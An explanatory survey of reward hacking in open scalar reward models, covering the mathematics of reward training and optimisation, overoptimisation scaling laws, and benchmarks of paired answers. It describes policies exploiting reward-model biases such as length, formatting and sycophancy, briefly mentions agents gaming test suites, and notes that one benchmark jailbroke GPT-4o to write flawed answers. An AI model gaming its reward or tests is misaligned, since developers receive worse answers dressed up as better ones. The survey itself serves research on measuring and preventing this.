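# Reward hacking in open-source scalar reward models and how to measure it

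## What a scalar reward model is and what it means to hack one

A scalar reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number estimating how much people would like the answer. Developers use these models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of training that makes a chatbot's answers more helpful and more pleasant to read. People cannot rate every answer that training produces, so the reward model's score replaces their ratings. The score has errors, and a language model trained to raise it can end up exploiting them, so that its answers earn more reward without getting better. Researchers call this reward hacking. Outsiders can study it most directly in open-source reward models, which anyone can download and test.

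### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the better answer as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". The labels can come from people or from a language model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained many of its reward models on a mixture of about 270,000 pairs, all labeled by GPT-4o. A reward model trained on such data approximates GPT-4o's preferences, and it approximates human preferences only as far as the two agree.

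The reward model itself is an ordinary language model with a new last step. A language model turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and normally uses it to predict the next word. A reward model takes the final hidden state for the prompt and answer together, multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, and adds up the results. The list of weights is the reward head. In the notation of Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, slightly simplified, the score is

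r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, h the final hidden state and w the reward head. For a large example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model that NVIDIA built by putting a linear head of this kind on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters. Everything the network has computed about the answer passes through that one sum. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) objects to exactly this, on the ground that the hidden state holds useful information about how answers relate to one another and the single score throws it away.

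To fit the weights, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It converts two scores into a probability that the first answer is the preferred one:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the actual label, which equals log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). Training adjusts the reward head, and usually the language model beneath it, until the average loss over all pairs is low.

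If two answers score 2.0 and 1.0, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred, because exp(2.0) is about 7.39, exp(1.0) is about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum is about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the first answer is labeled as preferred and 1.31 if the second is. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because the difference is still 1.0. The added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair always respond to the same prompt.

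A score therefore has no natural zero and means little on its own. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran an open reward model over several public sets of preference pairs. The chosen answers in HH-RLHF averaged −4.23, while the rejected answers in Arena Human Preference averaged 12.08. They warn against ranking the datasets by these figures.

The loss also doesn't depend on why one answer was preferred to another. If longer answers win more often in the training pairs, a reward model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores, whether or not their length made them better. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) argues that scalar reward models have trouble with unfamiliar data and with prompts that require reasoning because they fit superficial patterns like this one.

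### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change any model's weights. Malik and colleagues used N = 16 in their tests, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went up to 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers can also use the scores to filter training data, by sampling many answers and training a model on the highest-scoring ones.

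Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the language model being trained, which is called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. One common algorithm, GRPO, takes a group of answers to the same prompt and subtracts their average score from each answer's score, so the arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores cancels out.

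Developers often penalise the policy for its KL divergence from the model it started as, because a reward model's scores become less trustworthy as the policy drifts towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training. KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average, over answers the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the new policy than under the old one. It is zero when the two policies are identical. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

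Best-of-N also moves the answers away from the starting policy. The distance, measured as KL divergence, depends only on N and equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and about 10 for N = 60,000. These figures do not apply to reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

### Beside checkers and judges

Scalar reward models, which some papers such as *RRC* (2026) call discriminative, are no longer the only source of reward, and for many tasks they are no longer the main one. Rewards can also come from automatic checkers, which are programs that test whether a maths answer matches the known result or whether code passes its tests. Another source is generative reward models, or judges, which are language models that typically reason in words about answers before scoring them or picking the best one.

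Developers tend to prefer a checker where one is possible. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes rewards from rules and verifiers as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task checkable whenever possible, since a policy can find the flaws in a learned reward more easily than those in a checker. But most requests for advice or a short story have no checkable answer. Even in mathematics the rule can be hard to write. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives two examples, proofs and results that can be written in many equivalent ways.

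Several developers therefore mix their rewards. For Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists rules, a judge that compares each answer with a reference answer, and, for queries with no reference, a scalar reward model trained on human preferences. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a similar mix for another open model. Its outcome reward models, which score a finished answer, make training efficient and give less noisy scores than its generative reward models, but policies hack them more easily.

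NVIDIA has moved away from scalar scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes the successor to the system with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. The new system compares answers in pairs, using a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters. The recipe came from a sister model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) explains that model's use of a generative reward model by citing earlier work in which such reward models generalised better, which should leave less room for reward hacking.

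However, a judge that reasons at length before every verdict uses a lot of compute, as *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stresses, and training a policy requires a great many verdicts. Such a judge is also not always more accurate. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that scalar reward models did better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters, though generative ones improved much more with size. A small scalar model is therefore still a sensible choice for a team with a modest budget.

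Rufus-Air, a training recipe that Amazon researchers published in September 2026, shows how such a team uses a scalar reward model. Checkers supply the reward in the early reinforcement-learning stages, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open scalar model with 8 billion parameters, supplies it in the last of the recipe's eight stages. Chang and colleagues put that stage last to shorten the time the policy spends training on the reward that is easiest to game. They also excluded complex instructions and agent tasks from it because the reward model could not judge them reliably. During the stage, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers, so the gains are not direct evidence that people liked them more.

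To keep answers short in this run, the team lowered the scores of over-long answers, but only when the raw score was positive. The zero point is arbitrary under the mathematics above, so which over-long answers were penalized was partly arbitrary too.

### What "open-source" allows

For a reward model, "open-source" usually means that its developers have published the weights. Sometimes they also release the preference data, and sometimes they only describe it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents eight open reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and describes the 40 million preference pairs behind them, 26 million of which were curated. An earlier Skywork mixture of 80,000 pairs was available, so Malik and colleagues could train their own reward models on it, on the GPT-4o pairs, and on both together. Access to the data lets researchers study how it affected the model.

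With only a reward model's weights, anyone can write an answer designed to fool the model and see what score the answer gets. Malik and colleagues ran their benchmark on more than 100 reward models, both leading existing models and new ones they had trained. A researcher can also read the hidden state h for any answer, compare it with the hidden state for a better or worse one, and change the reward head w to see which scores move. Liu and colleagues did all of this with eight open models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Outsiders can't do any of it with a reward model that a company keeps private, so they can only infer whether what they learn from open models applies to private ones.

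### Bias, exploitation and overoptimisation

A toy reward model makes the vocabulary clearer. Its hidden state has two entries, one for how sound an answer is and one for how polished it looks, and its reward head is w = (1, 0.5). (Real hidden states have thousands of unnamed entries.) In this example, people care only about soundness.

A sound but plain answer with hidden state (2, 0) scores 2.0. A flawed but polished one with hidden state (0.5, 3.2) scores higher, at 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 2.1. A bias is a systematic error in a reward model's scores, and here it is the weight of 0.5 on polish. The bias exists whether or not anyone trains a policy, and a researcher can measure it with just a set of well-chosen answers.

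Suppose we train a policy against these scores, and its answers start at (2, 0). Polish is easy to add, so after a while the answers reach (2, 2) and score 3.0, a full point more, though they are no sounder. Exploiting the bias in this way is reward hacking, which means gaining reward through errors in the reward model without improving the answer. With further training, the policy may begin to trade soundness for polish. At (1.5, 4), the score has risen to 3.5, but true quality has dropped. This stage, in which the reward model's score keeps rising as quality falls, is called overoptimisation.

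Definitions of "reward hacking" vary. Wang and colleagues use the term only for optimisation that makes the answers worse by the true standard, which would exclude the middle step of the toy example. A wider definition that includes this step is more useful for measurement, because a policy that improves only in polish already shows where the reward model is weak. In real systems, the equivalents of polish are features such as length, formatting, politeness and agreement with the user. Wang and colleagues describe exploiting such surface features as the most common form of reward hacking.

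A policy won't necessarily exploit a reward model's bias. Best-of-N can select a polished but flawed answer only if the policy writes one among its N attempts, and a KL penalty can keep a policy from reaching the answers on which the reward model errs most. Agents can also game a test suite or a grading script, as in the cases from the evaluation group METR that *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites. These agents exploit the test or script rather than a reward model's scores, and a separate literature covers them.

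### Two meanings of "gold"

In the toy example, true quality was given. In practice, someone has to supply it, and researchers use the word "gold" for two different ways of doing so.

Collecting enough human labels to follow quality through a whole training run is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the better. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The experimenters optimise the small model's score, which is called the proxy reward. They also record the large model's score on the same answers, called the gold reward, but don't optimise it. As optimisation continues, the gold reward first rises and then falls. The experiment treats the gold reward as the truth by definition, but people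 would not necessarily agree with it.

A gold answer is a piece of text. Benchmarks such as the one Liu and colleagues built pair a sound, or gold, answer with a hacked answer that looks just as good but contains a flaw, and they measure how often a reward model scores the gold answer higher. People wrote or checked many of these answers, and the measurement doesn't use a gold reward. The large model in a synthetic experiment is also a reward model, so it too could score a hacked answer above a gold one.

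## How optimising a policy turns reward errors into bad answers

Training against a reward model shifts the policy towards high-scoring answers, including those that score high by mistake. For the usual training objective, a short formula gives the size of that shift.

### Reweighting answers by their reward

The previous section wrote the strength of the KL penalty as β. Most theoretical work writes it as 1/β, so from here on a larger β means a weaker penalty and more pressure to raise the reward. The policy that maximises this objective is

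π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. To get the new policy, take each answer's old probability, multiply it by exp(β · reward), and rescale.

The proof is short. By the definition of π_β, any policy π satisfies log(π/π₀) = log(π/π_β) + βr − log Z. Averaging both sides over the answers that π writes turns the two logarithms of ratios into KL divergences. Putting the result into the objective gives

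average reward − KL(π, π₀)/β = (log Z − KL(π, π_β))/β

Z doesn't depend on π, so the right-hand side is largest when KL(π, π_β) is zero, and that happens only when π equals π_β.

The toy reward model from the previous section gave 2.0 to a sound but plain answer and 2.1 to a flawed but polished one. Suppose the starting policy writes the sound answer 95% of the time and the flawed one 5% of the time. The reweighting multiplies the odds of the flawed answer by exp(0.1β). Its share rises to about 13% at β = 10, 51% at β = 30 and 89% at β = 50, so a lead of 0.1 is enough to make the worse answer more common when optimisation pressure is high.

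Real training only approximates this optimum. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, come close to it when training is near convergence and the model is flexible enough.

### Which features spread

The same formula describes what happens to any feature of the answers, such as a bulleted list or agreement with the user. Let g be 1 for answers with the feature and 0 for the rest. Shapira and colleagues prove that

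share of g under π_β − share of g under π₀ = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

where the covariance runs over the starting policy's answers to one prompt. When β is small, the right-hand side is roughly β · Cov(g, r). The feature therefore spreads if answers that have it score higher on average than answers that lack it. It doesn't have to be the reason they score higher.

As β grows, the share of answers with the feature changes at a rate equal to the covariance between g and r among the answers the policy writes at that value of β. So the feature becomes more common as long as it goes with higher reward in those answers. The shift also depends on how often the starting policy produces the feature. If it never does, reweighting can't introduce it.

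The direction can reverse under strong optimisation, because exp(βr) gives more and more weight to the highest scores as β grows. For example, half of a policy's answers might be sound and all score 0.5, while the other half are flawed, with 99 in 100 scoring 0 and one in 100 scoring 3. The flawed answers have the lower average, 0.03, and at β = 1 their share falls from 50% to 42%. With the same reward model at β = 2, their share is 65%, because the rare answers that score 3 now dominate.

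Best-of-N behaves similarly. It weights each answer by N · U^(N−1) instead of exp(βr), where U is the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than that answer. For large N, nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring answers.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers then ran best-of-N, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others. The gap in average score predicted the direction of change even though they had measured it on answers from a different language model.

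A reward model can have a small error on typical answers even when optimising against it produces mostly bad ones. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that rarely writes bad answers, with a reward that wrongly scores them above good ones. Suppose, in this model, that one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers is bad, and that bad answers deserve a score one point below good ones but get a score one point above. The mean squared error on the starting policy's answers is then just 0.004. Yet the optimal policy writes bad answers half the time at β ≈ 6.9 and 96% of the time at β = 10.

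The experiments used language-model judges on clinical notes and on a controlled sycophancy task. Correcting the judge with expert labels on the starting policy's outputs did not stop the hacking, but using labels on outputs that an optimised policy would be more likely to write reduced it.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on how much this happens in practice, using the gold reward model and the smaller proxies described in the previous section. The main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The team optimised it against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold reward. They set the starting policy's average reward to zero and scaled the gold reward to a variance of 1.

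They plotted the results against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root is a natural choice because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Two formulas fitted the gold reward R well:

- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. Both parameters are fitted separately for each method and each reward model. This β is unrelated to the β in exponential reweighting.

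If α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the best-of-N formula, for example, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N−1)/N, which reaches 6.25 when N is about 1,400.

| N | KL | d | Gold reward (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
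| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the benefit comes by N = 16. After the peak, the gold reward declines slowly because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. In this example, it would take about 200 billion samples per prompt to bring the gold reward back to zero. A team that uses best-of-N with a few dozen samples may never see overoptimisation, even if its reward model has serious errors.

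The best-of-N formula was also tested on new data. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to N = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), and its predictions remained accurate when they sampled up to N = 60,000 (a KL divergence of about 10). The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker because, although the team fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it on the rest, they had already seen complete runs when they chose its form. This formula also can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

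These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For example, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10 it chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At N = 100 it chose an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000 it chose one about a pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold reward model, which stands in for human judgement, was also wrong here, because it scored the pothole answer higher than the sponge.

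Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't capture errors of this kind. Two reward models may also share errors, and a shared error doesn't lower the gold reward.

### What KL divergence can and can't tell

Both improvement and overoptimisation take far more KL divergence in reinforcement learning than in best-of-N. In best-of-N, KL divergence grows roughly with log N, because every answer still comes from the starting policy. Each reinforcement learning step builds on the last, and Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

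KL divergence is therefore a poor measure for comparing how hard two methods have optimised. A policy can increase it by changing its wording in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, while a small, targeted change can alter the policy's behaviour a great deal and add little KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

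"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports PPO runs with several KL penalty strengths, in which the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance, so it acted like stopping training early. At a given distance, it raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. The paper's other runs therefore left the penalty out. The paper cautions that this result might be sensitive to the training settings, and PPO already limits how far the policy can move in a single update.

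Later evidence suggests that omitting the KL penalty is riskier than this implies. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared KL-penalised training with a method that has no reference policy and instead rewards varied output. The policies were open Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. With the KL penalty, the updates between successive policies stayed bounded. Without it, the 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimised severely, and tightening PPO's own limit on each update did not prevent this. The 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter policies reached similar KL divergences without an immediate collapse. Similar KL divergences can therefore accompany very different amounts of damage, even with one training method and one family of models.

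This is consistent with the early-stopping result. A penalty that works only by stopping the policy sooner doesn't make the reward model's errors less exploitable at the distance the policy reaches, but it is still useful to a developer who can't observe the gold reward and so doesn't know when to stop.

### Why the gold reward falls

It is easy to see why the gold reward should rise more slowly than the proxy. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward X plus independent random noise Z. Picking an answer with a very high score partly means picking one with lucky noise. This is regressional Goodhart, one of several versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If X and Z are both normally distributed, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy reward p is

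E[X | p] = E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the gold reward and the noise both have mean zero and their variances are equal, the expected gold reward is half the proxy reward. An answer that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected gold reward of 2, and one that scores 6 has 3. More noise makes this fraction smaller but never negative. Under these assumptions, a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward, so regressional Goodhart alone can't produce the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

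Exponential reweighting leads to the same conclusion without assuming normal distributions. If the reward is quality plus independent error, the weight exp(β · reward) splits into exp(β · quality) times exp(β · error). The second factor is the same on average for good and bad answers, so it cancels, and average quality rises with β exactly as it would with a perfect reward model. The error increases the KL divergence needed to reach a given quality, but it never lowers average quality.

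This argument needs the average of exp(β · error) to be finite, which fails if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward by putting a tiny probability on answers with huge errors. Its KL divergence from the starting policy stays close to zero, so a KL penalty doesn't rule it out, yet its answers are no better than the starting policy's. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, they prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit, as long as quality has no upper bound.

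Kwa and colleagues examined whether real reward models have heavy tails, using two open ones, a model based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. The team also searched for strings that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from the Llama model of about 13 and gain only 0.02 of reward. Kwa and colleagues could measure only the reward, not its error, and tested only two models, but nothing they found points to heavy tails as the main cause of overoptimisation.

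The more likely cause is that the reward model's error depends on the answer. In extremal Goodhart, the reward model tracks quality well on the kinds of answer it was trained on, but badly on the kinds that optimisation leads to. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. A reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher may do so however long they get, and the policy will then keep adding words after they stop helping.

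Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α, relative to the steady rise of the proxy reward, to regressional Goodhart, and the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. This is an interpretation, since they didn't measure the causes separately. A team could collect fresh labels during training and retrain the reward model, so that the policy covers the same total distance in k shorter stages. If α and β stay the same at each stage and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold reward of βd · log k. Under this interpretation, fresh labels would reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the regressional part. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

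### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's private models, so others had to rebuild the experiment to check it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) did so with open Pythia models as policies and proxies and AlpacaFarm's open reward model as gold, and found similarly shaped curves. But a very large N was impractical, so the researchers had to give 25% of the preference pairs noisy labels to make overoptimisation clearly visible under best-of-N. The need for this added noise is consistent with the slow decline in the table above.

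The pattern has also appeared with newer models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used PPO to train policies against a TinyLlama proxy, then scored them with a much larger gold reward model based on Llama3-8B. Overoptimisation began earlier when the proxy was trained on less data and was less accurate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) again found that best-of-N performance rose and then fell as N increased.

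Optimising a policy against a language-model judge can cause the same problem as optimising against a scalar reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies on the verdicts of such judges, using a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. In one run, they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a judge of the same size that reasoned before each verdict. The policy's gold Elo rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460.

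*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible courses for true quality under best-of-N and similar methods: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper presents a theorem that there is never more than one turning point. If the theorem holds, a developer with some true labels could search for the best N without worrying about a second peak.

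The theorem as stated is too general because it covers any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.05%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then picks a good answer 40% of the time at N = 1, 61% at N = 3, 3% at N = 50 and 99% at N = 10,000, so the rate has two turning points. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That may be a reasonable assumption for averages over many prompts, but the riddle shows how irregular a single prompt can be.

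The most direct revision came in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, explain why gold reward at first grows in proportion to the square root of KL divergence. Suppose the gold rewards of the starting policy's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For a policy with KL divergence K, a standard inequality from information theory limits the average gain to K/t + tσ²/2, whatever positive number we choose for t. The tightest limit comes from t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

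gain ≤ σ√(2K)

At a KL divergence of 6.25, no policy can gain more than about 3.5 standard deviations of reward, even with a perfect reward model. Aouad and colleagues prove a second limit that depends on the number of preference pairs used to train the proxy reward model. Once a policy reaches that limit, further optimisation can't help, so they recommend a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

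Their theory explains why the gold reward rises and levels off, but not why it falls. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward from the available comparisons, and optimising harder against such an estimate never lowers the expected gold reward. Trained reward models don't have this guarantee, so the βd term in Gao and colleagues' formula is still an empirical finding about how imperfectly trained proxies behave.

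The experiments in the same work used only open models. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a scalar reward head. For each of 128 new prompts, the team sampled 8,192 answers and compared best-of-N with exponential reweighting of the same answers. The best achievable gold reward grew with the amount of preference data in the same way under both methods. The team did not update a policy's weights, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

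## How benchmarks of paired answers measure hacking

Benchmarks of paired answers are useful when tracking true quality through a whole training run is impractical. They pair sound answers with flawed answers to the same prompts, of the kind a policy might learn to produce, and test whether a reward model scores the flawed ones lower. The results can reveal a bias that a policy could exploit, but they don't show reward hacking itself.

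### Counting wins

The two answers in a pair should differ only in one flaw. If the hacked answer is also longer or comes from a different author, the reward model may score it higher for one of those reasons, and the result is weak evidence of how the flaw affects the score.

Liu and colleagues, who built a benchmark called RewardHackBench to test their HARVE method, summarise the results as a gold-preference rate:

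gold-preference rate = (pairs in which the gold answer scores strictly higher) / (all pairs)

Other benchmarks call the same quantity accuracy and label the two answers "chosen" and "rejected", as in training data. The rate depends only on which answer scores higher, so researchers can compare reward models whose raw scores are on different scales.

A reward model that scored answers at random would have a rate of about 50%. A rate well below 50% means that the reward model rewards some feature of the hacked answers. A rate of exactly 50% could come from random scoring, or from a model that reliably scores the hacked answer lower in half of the pairs and higher in the rest.

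The rate also does not reflect how large each win is. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from a different team, gives an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. An open reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer and 4.47 to a copy made wrong by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. The first comparison counts as a full win for the correct answer, although under the Bradley–Terry formula a lead of 0.01 means the model prefers that answer with a probability of barely over 50%.

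Ties count against the gold answer under this definition, so a reward model that gave every answer the same score would get 0%. Exact ties are rare when scores have many decimal places. But some software stores scores in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart, so 4.48 and 4.47 become the same number. Ties are much more common among language-model judges that rate answers from 1 to 10. For these judges, Malik and colleagues split the credit in RewardBench 2, giving half a point when the right answer ties with one other for first place.

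### LLMBar and RewardBench

Zeng, Yu and colleagues designed the first of these benchmarks, LLMBar, to test language-model judges (*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, 2023). They thought existing test sets depended too much on taste. In two of those sets, human annotators agreed with each other only 63% and 66% of the time. LLMBar has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't, and expert annotators agreed on 94% of the labels.

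The team took 100 of the pairs from existing datasets, removing or repairing those without a clearly better answer. They made the other 319 to mislead, in four ways:

- For 134 "Neighbor" pairs, they looked in the same dataset for a similar but different instruction. A weak model, LLaMA-7B, usually wrote the good answer. The bad answer was a reply to the neighbouring instruction from a stronger source, such as ChatGPT or a human.
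- For 92 "GPTInst" pairs, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction and ChatGPT answered it.
- For 47 "GPTOut" pairs, GPT-4 wrote an answer that looked good but was unhelpful or wrong. It found this difficult, and most of its attempts were either correct or obviously bad.
- The researchers wrote the last 46 pairs by hand.

They then showed each automatically generated candidate pair to four ChatGPT-based judges, with the answers in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. This filter makes the pairs hard, but it favors pairs that ChatGPT gets wrong. ChatGPT-based judges scored below chance on the adversarial pairs, partly because of the filter. The filter lowers another model's score more when that model shares more of ChatGPT's mistakes.

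RewardBench applied the idea to reward models. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, point out that developers had been testing reward models on held-out preference data, where disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to between 60% and 70%. They assembled 2,985 pairs with a verifiable reason to prefer one answer, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other, and sorted them into chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. The hard chat section has 456 pairs, including all 419 from LLMBar. A separate section kept the older preference test sets for comparison.

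In many of the other pairs, the chosen answer comes from a stronger author than the rejected one. In the easiest chat subset, the chosen answers come from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. In the mathematics subset, people wrote the chosen answers and a language model wrote the rejected ones. A reward model can rank such pairs correctly by detecting which author is stronger, without checking the answers.

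The Neighbor pairs in LLMBar reverse this, because the stronger writer has answered the wrong question. Starling-RM-7B-alpha, an open reward model, scored 98.0% on the chat section and 43.5% on the hard chat section. A reward model that prefers the style of stronger writers would probably score this way, but the scores don't prove that Starling has that preference. Neither section can separate style from substance, because the stronger writer's style goes with the better answer in chat and with the worse answer in hard chat.

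### RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues tried to break that link by having the same model, GPT-4o, write both answers. For chat, they used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into the chosen answers. People verified the chat answers. For mathematics and code, the team sampled several answers to each problem and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The exception is harmful requests in the safety section, where an uncensored Llama model wrote the rejected answers because GPT-4o would refuse to write them.

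The team also varied style separately from correctness. GPT-4o's answers were long and used Markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer as plain text and condensed it into a short version. With three versions of the chosen answer and three of the rejected one, every prompt gives nine comparisons:

| | Rejected: short | Rejected: long, plain | Rejected: long, Markdown |
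|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Chosen: long, plain** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Chosen: long, Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, and the wrong answer has it in the hard ones. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that judges content should do well on every set, while one that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy set and badly on the hard one. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best average in the original tests, got 89.0% on easy, 74.7% on normal and 46.6% on hard. The facts and errors are the same in all three sets, so the 42-point drop from easy to hard comes from presentation.

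A high score on the hard set alone doesn't show that a reward model ignores style, so it is informative only alongside the score on the easy set. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that the team used as a scorer, got 69.4% on hard, the highest among the 20 models with the best averages, but only 57.5% on easy. That pattern suggests a bias towards short, plain answers.

The style control isn't perfect either. In the chat section, the long plain answers average 351 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) when correct and 406 when wrong. In Markdown, the averages are 423 and 489. The wrong answer is therefore about 16% longer in the long "normal" comparisons, which are meant to be even. For mathematics and code, the lengths differ by about 3% at most.

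Some hard comparisons in chat pair a correct 40-token summary with a detailed answer of nearly 500 tokens that contains an error. The benchmark counts a preference for the detailed answer as a mistake, which is right if the answers are judged only on factual accuracy. But the detailed answer also contains more correct information, and some readers might choose it for that reason.

### RewardBench 2

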